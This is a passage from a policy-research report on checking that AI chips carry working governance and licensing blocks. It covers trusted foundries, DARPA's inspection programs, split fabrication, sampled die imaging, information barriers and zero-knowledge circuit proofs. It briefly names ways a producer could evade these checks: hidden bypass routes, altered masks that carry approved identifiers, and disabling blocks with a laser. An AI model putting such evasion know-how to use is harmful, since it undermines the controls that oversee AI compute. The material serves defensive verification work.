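Mak attributed much of the problem to cost. A leading-edge factory cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more a year to run. To recover that money, manufacturers concentrated on large orders for consumer electronics. The Pentagon ordered small numbers of unusual chips and often needed them for decades, so it had little influence on what the industry built.

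The accreditation rules also kept factories out. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), by a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, explains that the highest category, 1A, essentially requires a factory to have clearance for secret work. This excludes most foreign plants, and other requirements deter some American ones. In 2017 the most advanced process in the program was GlobalFoundries' 32-nanometer process, although commercial foundries already offered 16 and 14 nanometers. The best process at any other accredited supplier was 90 nanometers.

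In 2018 GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometer process on hold. Semiconductor Engineering reported that the military's access to secure US foundry capacity then ended at 14 nanometers. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a new ten-year Pentagon contract worth up to $3.1 billion for chips from its Category 1A plants, and the company's more recent *From Fab to the Field* lists accredited plants in New York and Vermont. GlobalFoundries has never brought a 7-nanometer process into production, so these plants could not make an H100 or a newer AI chip.

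### DARPA's TRUST program

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took the other approach, inspecting the chip, in its TRUST in Integrated Circuits program. DARPA assumed that untrusted companies would design or fabricate the chips, and it accepted only checks with measurable performance. According to DARPA's *TRUST*, the checks were meant to detect any change to the chip, malicious or not.

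In *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, Collins (2008), a DARPA official, describes three tasks in which contractors had to find changes made during the design of a custom chip, during its fabrication in an untrusted foundry, or in the configuration of an FPGA. Collins thought that finding changes made during design might be the hardest. Ordinary design software checks that a chip does everything in its specification, but generally not that it does nothing else. A verifier has the same difficulty in showing that no route bypasses a governance feature.

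MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a government red team, and a group at the University of Southern California made a common set of test chips for all contractors. For the foundry task, DARPA let contractors delayer only one device, though they could also use nondestructive measurements.

Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, give the targets that contractors had to reach in the first of three yearly phases:

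| | Untrusted foundry | Untrusted design of a custom chip | Untrusted design for an FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered transistors found | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| False alarms per good transistor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Transistors in the test chip | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Time allowed, people and machines | 480 hours | 480 hours | 480 hours |

These targets were modest relative to the size of an AI chip. At one false alarm per 1,000 transistors, an inspector would have to explain about 80 million false alarms on an H100. At 100,000 transistors per 480 hours, checking the whole chip would take about 44,000 years. Checking only one of Petrie's security blocks, which has just under 40,000 transistors, would take eight days and produce about 40 false alarms. DARPA tightened the targets in each later phase, and software has improved since, but a verifier who knows where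 to look still has far less to check.

The metrics paper also explains how to check a contractor's claims. To show with 90% confidence that a method finds 90% of altered transistors, a test needs at least 21 altered transistors, and the method has to find them all. With 1,000, the method has to find at least 913. A method that gives one verdict per chip, such as a fingerprint of total power, needs many more test chips. By the paper's formula, it would have to clear about 2,300 unaltered chips without a mistake to show with the same confidence that its false alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. Most fingerprint studies on real hardware used ten chips or fewer.

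Wilt and his colleagues reject past good performance as evidence, because an adversary may leave many designs alone when the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit, then alter one that matters. They conclude that trusted people have to measure every design that passes through an untrusted step. They also assume that the adversary has the resources of a state and can make changes, so they ask only whether anyone can detect those changes. Both assumptions fit a treaty verifier well.

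DARPA's public description of TRUST gives the targets but not the detection rates contractors achieved. Collins called the goals "extremely challenging" near the start of the program. Tests on the chips may have produced excellent results that DARPA never released, but a verifier can't base a published sensitivity figure on them.

### IRIS, and checking chips without a design

DARPA's next program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), dealt with chips for which the buyer has little documentation. It is unrelated to Huang's infrared inspection method, also called IRIS. According to DARPA's *IRIS*, the program aimed to work out what a chip does without destroying it, starting from a limited specification, and to judge a chip's reliability from a few samples.

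An importing state would be in a similar position. DARPA described working out how a chip's devices connect as an NP-complete problem, meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the circuit grows. Engineers at the University of Southern California were to supply about ten test designs over three years, according to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011).

One public result is a scanning optical microscope that SRI International, a contractor, delivered to the Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, to help it identify counterfeit chips (DARPA 2014). ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, reports that the microscope uses an infrared laser, which makes the two IRIS methods even easier to confuse. The outlet also relays DARPA's claim that the instrument can analyze a chip at the nanometer level and reveal its construction, modifications and functions. DARPA's announcement gives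 no error rates, and the agency lists the program as complete.

The Crane laboratory's work on counterfeits shows why a test that worked once may stop working. At the National Academies workshop, Brett Hamilton of the laboratory described used chips sold as new and completely different chips from unknown factories that copied the original's behavior. He said counterfeiters kept changing their tactics, so detection tools had to keep changing too. Most counterfeiters want money, but a producer who wanted to fake a governance feature could put far more effort into passing one particular test.

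### Splitting fabrication between two factories

IARPA, which also ran the RAVEN imaging program, tried to use a foreign foundry without trusting it. Polla (2011) presented the plan to potential contractors in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*. A leading foreign foundry would make the transistors and perhaps the first layer or two of wiring, using 15 to 25 masks. A secure US plant would add the remaining wiring with 1 to 8 masks. The foreign foundry would not see the complete circuit, so it would not know which transistors were worth attacking. If the foundry added a circuit of its own anyway, the program's designers expected either to find that circuit or to leave it without power.

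IARPA wanted "near 100% assurance" and planned to move from 130 to 22 nanometers in four years. One idea was to have the foreign foundry make a regular array of identical patterns, which the US plant would wire into a particular chip. Inspectors could spot a deviation in the array more easily than in an ordinary layout, but the chip would perform worse.

Choosing where the plan should divide the work was difficult. Polla pointed out that the first wiring layer is as fine as the transistors beneath it, so a US plant that started there would need nearly the same equipment as the foreign one. Higher layers have coarser wires that an older plant could make, but the foreign foundry would then see more of the circuit.

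In a paper whose abstract SemiWiki reprints, researchers split fabrication after the first metal layer and tested chips made at 130 nanometers, the program's starting process. They reported that the method was secure, with almost no loss of speed or increase in area. Six years after Polla's presentation, the NDIA group found many problems still unsolved. The two factories have to align their masks to each other and use compatible materials. Each pairing of factories in effect creates a new process, for which someone has to develop and test standard circuit blocks. The group cites an industry executive's estimate that companies spend about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC alone. The factories would also have to share some of their most closely guarded secrets. NDIA concluded that split fabrication would not be practical soon, but said new ideas could change this.

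Hiding the circuit from the foundry also would not help against a producer whose designer and foundry work together, because the designer can supply the missing layers. A verifier could instead have a neutral plant add the upper wiring, including the wires from each security block to the logic it guards, and would then know that those wires were there. The foreign foundry could still put a bypass in the layers it made. This use does not appear in the sources on split fabrication, and it would face the same alignment and secrecy problems.

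### Accepting commercial factories

By 2016, Pentagon officials were looking for alternatives. Kerry Bernstein of DARPA told the National Academies workshop that for advanced processes "the trusted foundry era is over". Kristen Baldwin, a senior defense engineering official, said the Pentagon had to get both trust and access from the commercial market. A Department of Defense budget document for 2018 lists a project called "New Trust Approach", alongside plans to improve the department's ability to evaluate parts. In 2017, according to Design & Reuse's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, the department was working on technologies that would let any foundry make classified chips, and it hoped to use several leading-edge factories by 2019.

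The NDIA group proposed replacing the single standard of accreditation with three levels of trust. The level would depend on how much harm a compromised chip could do and how threatening its environment was. Using an accredited factory would become one way of meeting the requirement instead of the only way. The group still recommended accredited factories for any chip whose logic had to remain secret.

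For other chips, NDIA suggested taking apart a random sample and comparing each layer with the design, for example once per production lot. It estimated the cost at $100,000 to $500,000 per check. An industry executive told the group that his company could reconstruct a 14-nanometer design from one to five samples.

In the earlier example of 5 million AI chips, checking one chip from each of the 4,000 lots would cost between $400 million and $2 billion, or about 0.3% to 1.3% of the run's value. If the imaging could detect the change, this would almost always catch a change to 10,000 chips, whether the producer spread them evenly across the lots or put them all in eight. The actual cost would probably be higher, because NDIA had smaller military chips in mind, and the earlier estimate for imaging just one layer of an H100 was $180,000.

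NDIA expected the Joint Federated Assurance Center to develop the military's ability to delayer chips. In a 2013 law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create the center, a network of defense laboratories that evaluate software and hardware for weapons programs. NDIA was less sure how the center's methods would spread to industry. The NSA has since published guidance on FPGAs through the center, with levels of assurance that depend on the consequences of a compromise. Program managers can use the guidance to choose precautions, but it doesn't give a measured probability of finding an altered chip.

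The newer approach has not replaced accreditation. GlobalFoundries still promotes its accredited plants, and the 2023 contract runs for ten years. Commercial buyers have a similar problem. At a January 2026 event held by NIST, the US standards agency, Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* that cloud companies have to verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone. An IBM speaker described a nondestructive method that uses data collected during fabrication. This could help a verifier link a finished chip to its production records, but the verifier would have to trust the factory's measurements or make its own.

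The public record is thin, so the research may have succeeded without the results being published. Mak said that GAO had reviewed verification techniques, other ways of manufacturing and a government-owned factory, and that all of them had risks and limitations, but that the details were sensitive. Still, even with its own designs, a large budget and more than a decade of research, the Pentagon continued to pay for approved factories.

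### What carries over to a treaty

The Pentagon had several advantages that a verifier facing a rival state would not have, but a few of its problems would not apply.

| | The Pentagon | A treaty verifier facing a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of factory | Its own | The producer's |
| Factory staff | The US government investigates and clears them | The rival state may direct them |
| Change of owner | The US government can attach conditions | The verifier probably has no say |
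| Design files | Its contractors hold them | The producer holds them and wants them secret |
| Share of the factory's output | Small | Every AI chip that the treaty covers |
| Secrecy from the factory | Often essential | Unnecessary for a published feature |

The first three rows mean that the Pentagon's form of process trust would not work against a rival state. A background check depends on police and intelligence records that the rival government controls. The Pentagon stopped treating two familiar plants as cleared when an owner from a friendly country bought them. By the same standard, a verifier could not accredit a factory that answered to an adversary.

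A US regulator overseeing an American designer and a Taiwanese foundry would be somewhere in between, because it could make sales depend on inspections but could not give the foundry's staff security clearances.

The last two rows favor the verifier. Accreditation excluded foreign factories in large part because of secrecy, but a foundry can know everything about a licensing circuit without weakening it, as long as the chip-specific secrets stay out of the design. Treaty rules could also cover a leading foundry's biggest customers, which would give it more reason to cooperate than the Pentagon's small orders did.

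### Monitoring factories and locking machines

Scher and Thiergart propose locating AI chips at the factory and tracking them from there. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers because the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor. If the chips are to report their own locations, they must also leave the factory with the right on-chip mechanisms.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that continuous monitoring would be better at counting chips than at showing what is in them. Cameras and inspectors can follow wafers, record which lots used which machines and watch rejects being destroyed, which would supply the complete list of chips that a random sample depends on. But a camera can't see a changed connection a few nanometers wide, and years of seeing a factory run properly give an inspector the kind of evidence that Wilt and his colleagues reject.

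Aarne and Petrie go further in their plan for factories that make guarantee processors. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorize any other design. Each major bloc might keep a person at every production site, with strict access controls and background checks on employees, including for links to intelligence agencies. The background checks have the problem just described if the producer's own government has to supply the records.

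Locking machines to approved designs would prevent accidental or casual design changes, but it would stop a state only if the machines could reliably recognize a design. A lithography machine normally reads a mask's identifier, not its pattern, so an altered mask with an approved identifier could pass. The verifier would also have to trust the software and the manufacturer's service engineers, and check that nobody had replaced the lock. A producer could avoid the lock entirely by using a machine in an undeclared factory.

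The locks would also be awkward to use in a leading foundry, where machines switch between many customers' designs. They would suit a factory that made only guarantee processors. Such a factory might not need the most advanced process, because the AI chip would still do the arithmetic. That would help, since the Pentagon found many more trusted suppliers for older technologies than for new ones. The NDIA group similarly recommends that designers put the sensitive part of a circuit on a separate chip and have only that chip made in a trusted factory. A neutral body could even own the factory. An older process might not be enough for the interlock version of flexHEG, which has to handle all of an AI chip's network traffic.

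A security block inside an AI chip can't be separated in this way, because the same foundry has to make the block and the processor around it. The verifier would therefore have to monitor one of the world's few leading-edge factories. With a guarantee processor, the verifier could rely on process trust for the small chip and use product tests only for its connection to the AI chip. It would need to run those tests on finished boards, because the company that assembles them may not be approved.

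## Letting inspectors see enough without giving away the design

In a refusal trial, testers withhold a license and check that the chip stops. These trials reveal none of the producer's secrets, because any customer could run them, but they can't rule out a hidden bypass or a subtle change to the circuitry. To check for those, an inspector needs the layout, detailed images of the die or access to the test ports, which a competitor or rival state would also most like to have. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state may believe that the openness it needs to prove its compliance would make it less secure. They consider this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

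### Three secrets

A chip's design belongs to its designer, who has spent years on it. An image of one layer of the H100's die has about 33 trillion pixels, so nobody could memorize it, and a thief would need to carry a storage device out.

The **manufacturing process** belongs to the foundry, which may be in another country and have no say in the agreement. The process secrets include the shapes of the foundry's standard cells, the dimensions of its transistors, and recipes such as temperatures and gas mixtures. Any sharp image of a die shows the shapes and dimensions, even if the circuit itself is public, and an inspector could memorize a few of the dimensions. The recipes mostly don't appear in images, and an inspector of finished chips doesn't need them.

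The governance feature's keys and weaknesses are the smallest secrets and the most damaging to lose. A private key may have only 256 bits, which fit on a scrap of paper. The verifier doesn't need that key to check one of Petrie's main security blocks, which uses a public key. Weaknesses are harder to keep from inspectors, because finding them is part of the job. An inspector from a rival state could find a flaw, keep quiet about it and use it on its own side's chips. A treaty could require inspectors to report flaws to both sides, but it would be hard to prove that an inspector had withheld one. Baker and colleagues suggest patches for flawed firmware. For flawed hardware, they list only revoking keys, no longer using the chips, or verifying in some other way.

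### Showing only part of the die

The simplest compromise is to photograph only the governance block and the wiring around it. If inspectors photographed a hundred of Petrie's blocks, with a 20-micrometer margin on every side, they would see 0.36 square millimeters per layer, or 0.04% of the H100's die. Technicians could thin the silicon only above those places, leaving the rest covered.

Inspectors would learn that the blocks are present and connected to their immediate surroundings. The designer would reveal very little, but the foundry would reveal more, since a block of 9,000 gates probably contains many of the foundry's most common cells. The verifier would also have to trust the producer about the other 99.96% of the die, which could contain a bypass.

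Inspectors could rely less on trust if they chose at random which parts of the layout to see. Before anyone opens a chip, the producer would divide each layer of the layout into squares 20 micrometers wide, about two million for the H100, and commit to each square with its own hash. It would add a secret random number to each square before hashing, so that inspectors couldn't use the hashes to confirm guesses about the layout. Inspectors would then pick squares at random, and the producer would disclose the layout of only those squares. If they picked 2,000 squares, or 0.1% of a layer, they would very probably see at least one of several thousand scattered changes, but would almost certainly miss a single bypass. Nobody is publicly known to have tried this on a chip.

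### Publishing the design of the block

The producer could also use a security block whose circuit description is public, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Anyone can then study the block's logic, so neither side has to trust the other's description of it. Bellemare bases his case for open hardware on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule for military ciphers that a system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it.

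The block's layout may still have to stay confidential, because it follows the foundry's rules and uses its cells. The places where the block connects to the rest of the chip are also secret, and Petrie's design would have ten thousand of them. So even if the block's design is published, the verifier has to trust the producer about the connections. For a guarantee processor built into the AI chip itself, Petrie and Aarne suggest using dedicated blocks that the designer can publish, which would confine the secret connections to a few places.

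### A neutral laboratory

If inspectors need to see more than this, a neutral laboratory could compare the layout with the sampled chips for them and report only its findings. Baker and colleagues think producers may more easily trust a third party not to steal information or tamper with equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up and be less effective, partly because it lacks the intelligence services of a major state.

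Both sides would have to trust the laboratory's staff, and people without a stake would be hard to find because most engineers who can read the layout of a leading-edge chip work, or used to work, for the companies that make such chips. A joint inspection room avoids this problem by having staff from both sides work together on equipment that never leaves the room. However, the inspectors see the images themselves, so the producer cannot keep secret any design details they remember.

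Baker and colleagues discuss ways to limit what auditors can pass on. The auditors could report only a small amount of information, and volunteers could even agree to physical isolation. AI systems could also do the auditing, since their operators can wipe their memory afterward. In 2025 the researchers thought it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this.

States have accepted similar intrusions before. According to Baker, nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

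### A computer that answers "match" or "mismatch"

The two sides could instead keep anyone from seeing the microscope images. The microscope would send them to a computer that holds the approved layout. The computer would compare the images with the layout and display only "match" or "mismatch". Both sides would then watch someone destroy the computer's storage.

A one-word result can't reveal much of a design, even if the inspectors have rigged the machine. In a sample of 1,497 chips, the position of a single false "mismatch" could convey about 10.5 bits. About 40 false alarms could convey a 256-bit key. The producer would notice that many, but the two sides should still keep secret keys out of the machine.

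False alarms are a bigger problem. The comparison software that Dorschel and colleagues tested raised them on every chip, and a person had to review them. A machine limited to a one-word answer would therefore report "mismatch" for almost every chip that matches its design. It could instead show inspectors a small patch around each alarm. At the error rate assumed earlier, one gate in a million, an AI chip would produce 20,000 alarms, and patches 2 micrometers wide would reveal about 0.01% of the die. The designer could probably accept that, but the patches would clearly show the foundry's cells.

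Both sides also have to trust the machine that runs the comparison. The verifier will worry that it always displays "match", and the producer that it secretly stores the layout. Baker and colleagues warn that confidential computing is secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the hardware. A verifier who needed an advanced AI chip to run the comparison would have to trust the kind of chip it was trying to check. But older and simpler chips may be enough, because speed matters little here and Dorschel and colleagues needed only a laptop. Baker and colleagues suggest running a verifier's computations on devices from several suppliers, so that a backdoor in one of them would make the results disagree.

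Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, where the two sides could run computations on secret data. They intend it for checking how states use AI chips, and think such a scheme could work within a few years if states made a serious effort. The data center could also compare a chip's layout with microscope images of the chip. The microscope would need the same scrutiny as the data center, because it handles the images before anyone can encrypt them.

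### How arms controllers approached the same problem

Arms controllers have worked on this conflict for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead, while the host state wants to reveal nothing about how the warhead is built. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a closed system that measures the object, analyzes the secret data internally and displays only whether the object is valid. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, note that the host could tamper with such electronics, that the inspector could use them to snoop, and that a system both sides trust has so far proved difficult to build.

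Some proposals compare the object with a template, a set of measurements of an item the inspector already accepts as genuine. This avoids having to define what a warhead looks like, but the template is secret, so someone has to store and protect it.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret data. Inspectors would choose a reference warhead, for example by taking one from a missile on active duty, and compare other warheads with it. The method uses detectors filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. A simplified version goes like this:

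1. The host measures how many neutrons a genuine warhead lets through to each detector.
2. With no inspector present, the host prepares one set of detectors for each warhead. It adds enough bubbles to each detector in advance that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead, including the reference.
4. Both sides watch the neutron exposure and count the bubbles.

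Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with cubes of aluminum and steel, seven detectors and a total of about 1,200 bubbles. Two inches of steel let through roughly 31% of the neutrons, enough to produce about 380 bubbles, so the host would preload the detector behind a steel cube with 820. A genuine item then brings the count to 1,200, the same as if nothing had blocked the neutrons. The inspector sees about 1,200 everywhere, with random variation of about 35. Because the inspector could have predicted this result beforehand, it reveals only that the items match.

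If the host had swapped the steel for aluminum, which lets through about 53%, the count would have been about 1,460, far outside the random variation. The method confirmed a match when the item was identical to the reference, and it could distinguish items that differed significantly.

A cheating host could prepare detectors to match its fakes, but it doesn't know where the inspector will put them. Suppose there are ten items, one reference and nine fakes. The host's best plan is to prepare one correct set of detectors and nine false ones. This works only if the inspector puts the correct set on the reference, which has a one-in-ten chance. If a mismatch also has a 10% chance of going undetected, the host's overall chance of passing the test is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the test lowers this chance.

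The host's secrets are safe only if it follows the rules. When an item doesn't match, inspectors can learn something about it from the uneven counts, which Philippe and colleagues see as a possible deterrent to cheating. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a variant that uses slower neutrons and physically encrypts the data before anyone measures it, though the evidence comes from simulations.

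### Why a chip is harder than a warhead

Random assignment would suit chips well, because a producer preparing false reference data would not know which chip the data had to match. But the neutron method tolerates differences that matter in a chip. It produces seven numbers, one from each detector, and the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant difference. For chips, a bypass made of two cells among billions would have to count. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* also does not settle how variation between genuine objects would affect the test. Chips vary too, and the variation is visible at the scale of single cells.

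Warheads and chips differ even more in the choice of reference. A warhead on an active missile is a credible reference because a state that armed its missiles with fakes would undermine its own deterrent. A chip from a customer's server is credible only as an example of a working chip, and a cheating producer may have left the feature out of those chips. Comparing chips with each other can show that they are the same, but not that they contain the feature. The verifier still needs a reference design that somebody has reviewed, so comparing chips to a template doesn't remove the need to disclose the design to someone.

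### Proving something about a secret circuit

Cryptographers can prove facts about a design without disclosing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else, apart from details that both sides agree to disclose. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, use one to show that a secret circuit does the same thing as a public specification:

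1. The designer commits to its circuit in a hidden form that it can't change later.
2. It connects the circuit to the public specification as in ordinary equivalence checking, where an output of 1 means that the two disagree.
3. Its own software finds a logical proof that the output can never be 1. Each step combines two statements into a new one, until they reach a contradiction.
4. The verifier checks that every step is valid without seeing what the statements say.
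5. Further checks stop the designer from hiding a contradiction in its own circuit, which would let it "prove" anything.

The method is meant to withstand cheating by either side. The verifier also learns roughly how many gates the circuit has and how long the proof is.

*BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) covers a case where both sides have secrets. A buyer wants to check that a circuit design has a certain property before paying for it, without telling the seller what the property is. The two sides jointly run a solver on encrypted data, and only the buyer learns the answer. The table gives the size of each circuit in clauses, the short logical conditions that describe its gates. A simple AND gate needs three clauses.

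| Work | Circuit | Clauses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Adder for 10-bit numbers | 162 | 3 seconds |
| Shen and colleagues | Multiplier for 5-bit numbers | 436 | 3 minutes |
| Shen and colleagues | Multiplier for 6-bit numbers | 683 | 24 minutes |
| Shen and colleagues | Substitution table of the AES cipher | 700 | 29 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | Memory controller, relevant part only | 458 | 5 minutes |
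| Liu and colleagues | Test-port controller | 13,844 | 4 days |
| Liu and colleagues | Memory controller | 12,943 | 37 days |

The times from Shen and colleagues are for a faster version that also reveals a little about the structure of the proof.

At three clauses per gate, the AES table has about 230 gates, and one of Petrie's blocks is about 40 times as large. If engineers could split the block into 40 pieces, each as hard to prove as the AES table, proving them all would take about 20 hours. That estimate is optimistic because a signature check contains large multiplications, and in the experiments each extra bit made a multiplier eight or nine times slower to prove. At a factor of nine, a 16-bit multiplier would take about 160,000 years, and signature checks commonly multiply 256-bit numbers. Engineers would have to break the multiplications into very small steps, as Shen and colleagues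 recommend for large designs.

Liu and colleagues could shorten the memory controller check from 37 days to five minutes by removing the parts of the design that didn't affect the property. This requires the buyer to tell the seller which signal the property concerns, which a verifier could accept because the legal requirement is public anyway. But the same step hardly shrank the test-port controller. The memory controller check also covered only a single clock tick, and the method assumes that both sides follow the rules. A dishonest producer could feed in a different design, so the method would suit a commercial sale better than a treaty.

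A verifier may also want to hide its tests from the producer. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (Koll, Abbas and Rosulek, 2026) presents a way for a testing company to search a client's secret design for violations of a secret specification. Generating each test takes less than 80 milliseconds for designs with up to 100 input dimensions, so the two sides could run about a million tests a day. Like any testing, this could miss a bypass triggered by one rare input.

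### Proofs where secrecy matters most

The governance block needs a zero-knowledge proof less than any other part of the chip, because its designer can publish its design. The rest of the chip, about 20 billion gates, is secret, and the verifier mainly needs to know whether it lets data bypass the governance blocks.

A proof might answer that question without a solver, by running in secret the route search that reviewers could run on an open netlist. The producer would start from the memory and secretly mark every wire that unlicensed data can reach. The proof would then check that every gate with a marked input also has a marked output, unless the gate is a switch that a security block controls. If no input to the arithmetic units is marked, no route bypasses the blocks. At an assumed million gates a second, this would take about six hours, though keeping track of billions of hidden wires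 could make it much slower. As with the open search, test routes and the switches themselves would need separate checks. None of the three papers attempts such a proof.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the design file. A chip verifier receives silicon, and a producer could prove that one design is sound and manufacture another. This problem doesn't arise in the sale that Shen and colleagues describe, because the buyer receives the same design that the seller committed to. The neutron test also avoids it, because the neutrons pass through the object itself.

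To close the gap, someone has to compare the committed layout with images of a real die. A microscope could sign and encrypt its images, and the producer could prove that they match the layout without showing either to the verifier. But proofs on trillions of pixels would be far larger than those in the table. Both sides would also have to trust the microscope, so the cryptography would replace the comparison computer but not the whole information barrier.

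### How much the secrets are worth

Producers may overstate how much disclosure would harm them. Anyone can buy a chip and take it apart, and if the executive who spoke to the NDIA group was right, a few samples can be enough to reconstruct the design. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips. They also suggest that inspections may partly offset the harm to producers by making customers more confident in their products.

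There is a strong argument for letting inspectors photograph chips that are already on sale, since they would see nothing that a determined competitor couldn't. The argument is weaker for design files. A circuit description includes names, comments and a clear structure, which analysts working from images would take months to recover and might never recover fully. Giving inspectors a layout before production also gives a rival a head start. To avoid this, the producer could hand over only a hash of the layout at that stage and disclose the layout itself after the chips reach the market. The argument that competitors could see the design anyway doesn't apply to chips that a company or an army makes for its own use and never sells.

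The two sides could first practice on an older chip whose design has lost most of its commercial value. Baker reports that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Baker and colleagues point out that openness lets outsiders stress-test a verification method but may also help the inspected side find ways to fool it, especially if there is too little time to fix every flaw. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential, so that the inspected side also has to worry about checks it doesn't know about. Harack and colleagues similarly list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. For chips, the verifier could publish the block's design and the inspection rules but keep secret which squares of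 the die it will photograph and which licenses it will try.

A map of where the ten thousand blocks are is a harder case, because inspectors need it and so does anyone who wants to disable the blocks with a laser or an ion beam. Keeping it secret doesn't help against a state that built the chip, because that state drew the map. Secrecy does help against a smuggler or a private project, but only until one group takes a few chips apart and shares the locations, which are the same on every die from the same mask set.
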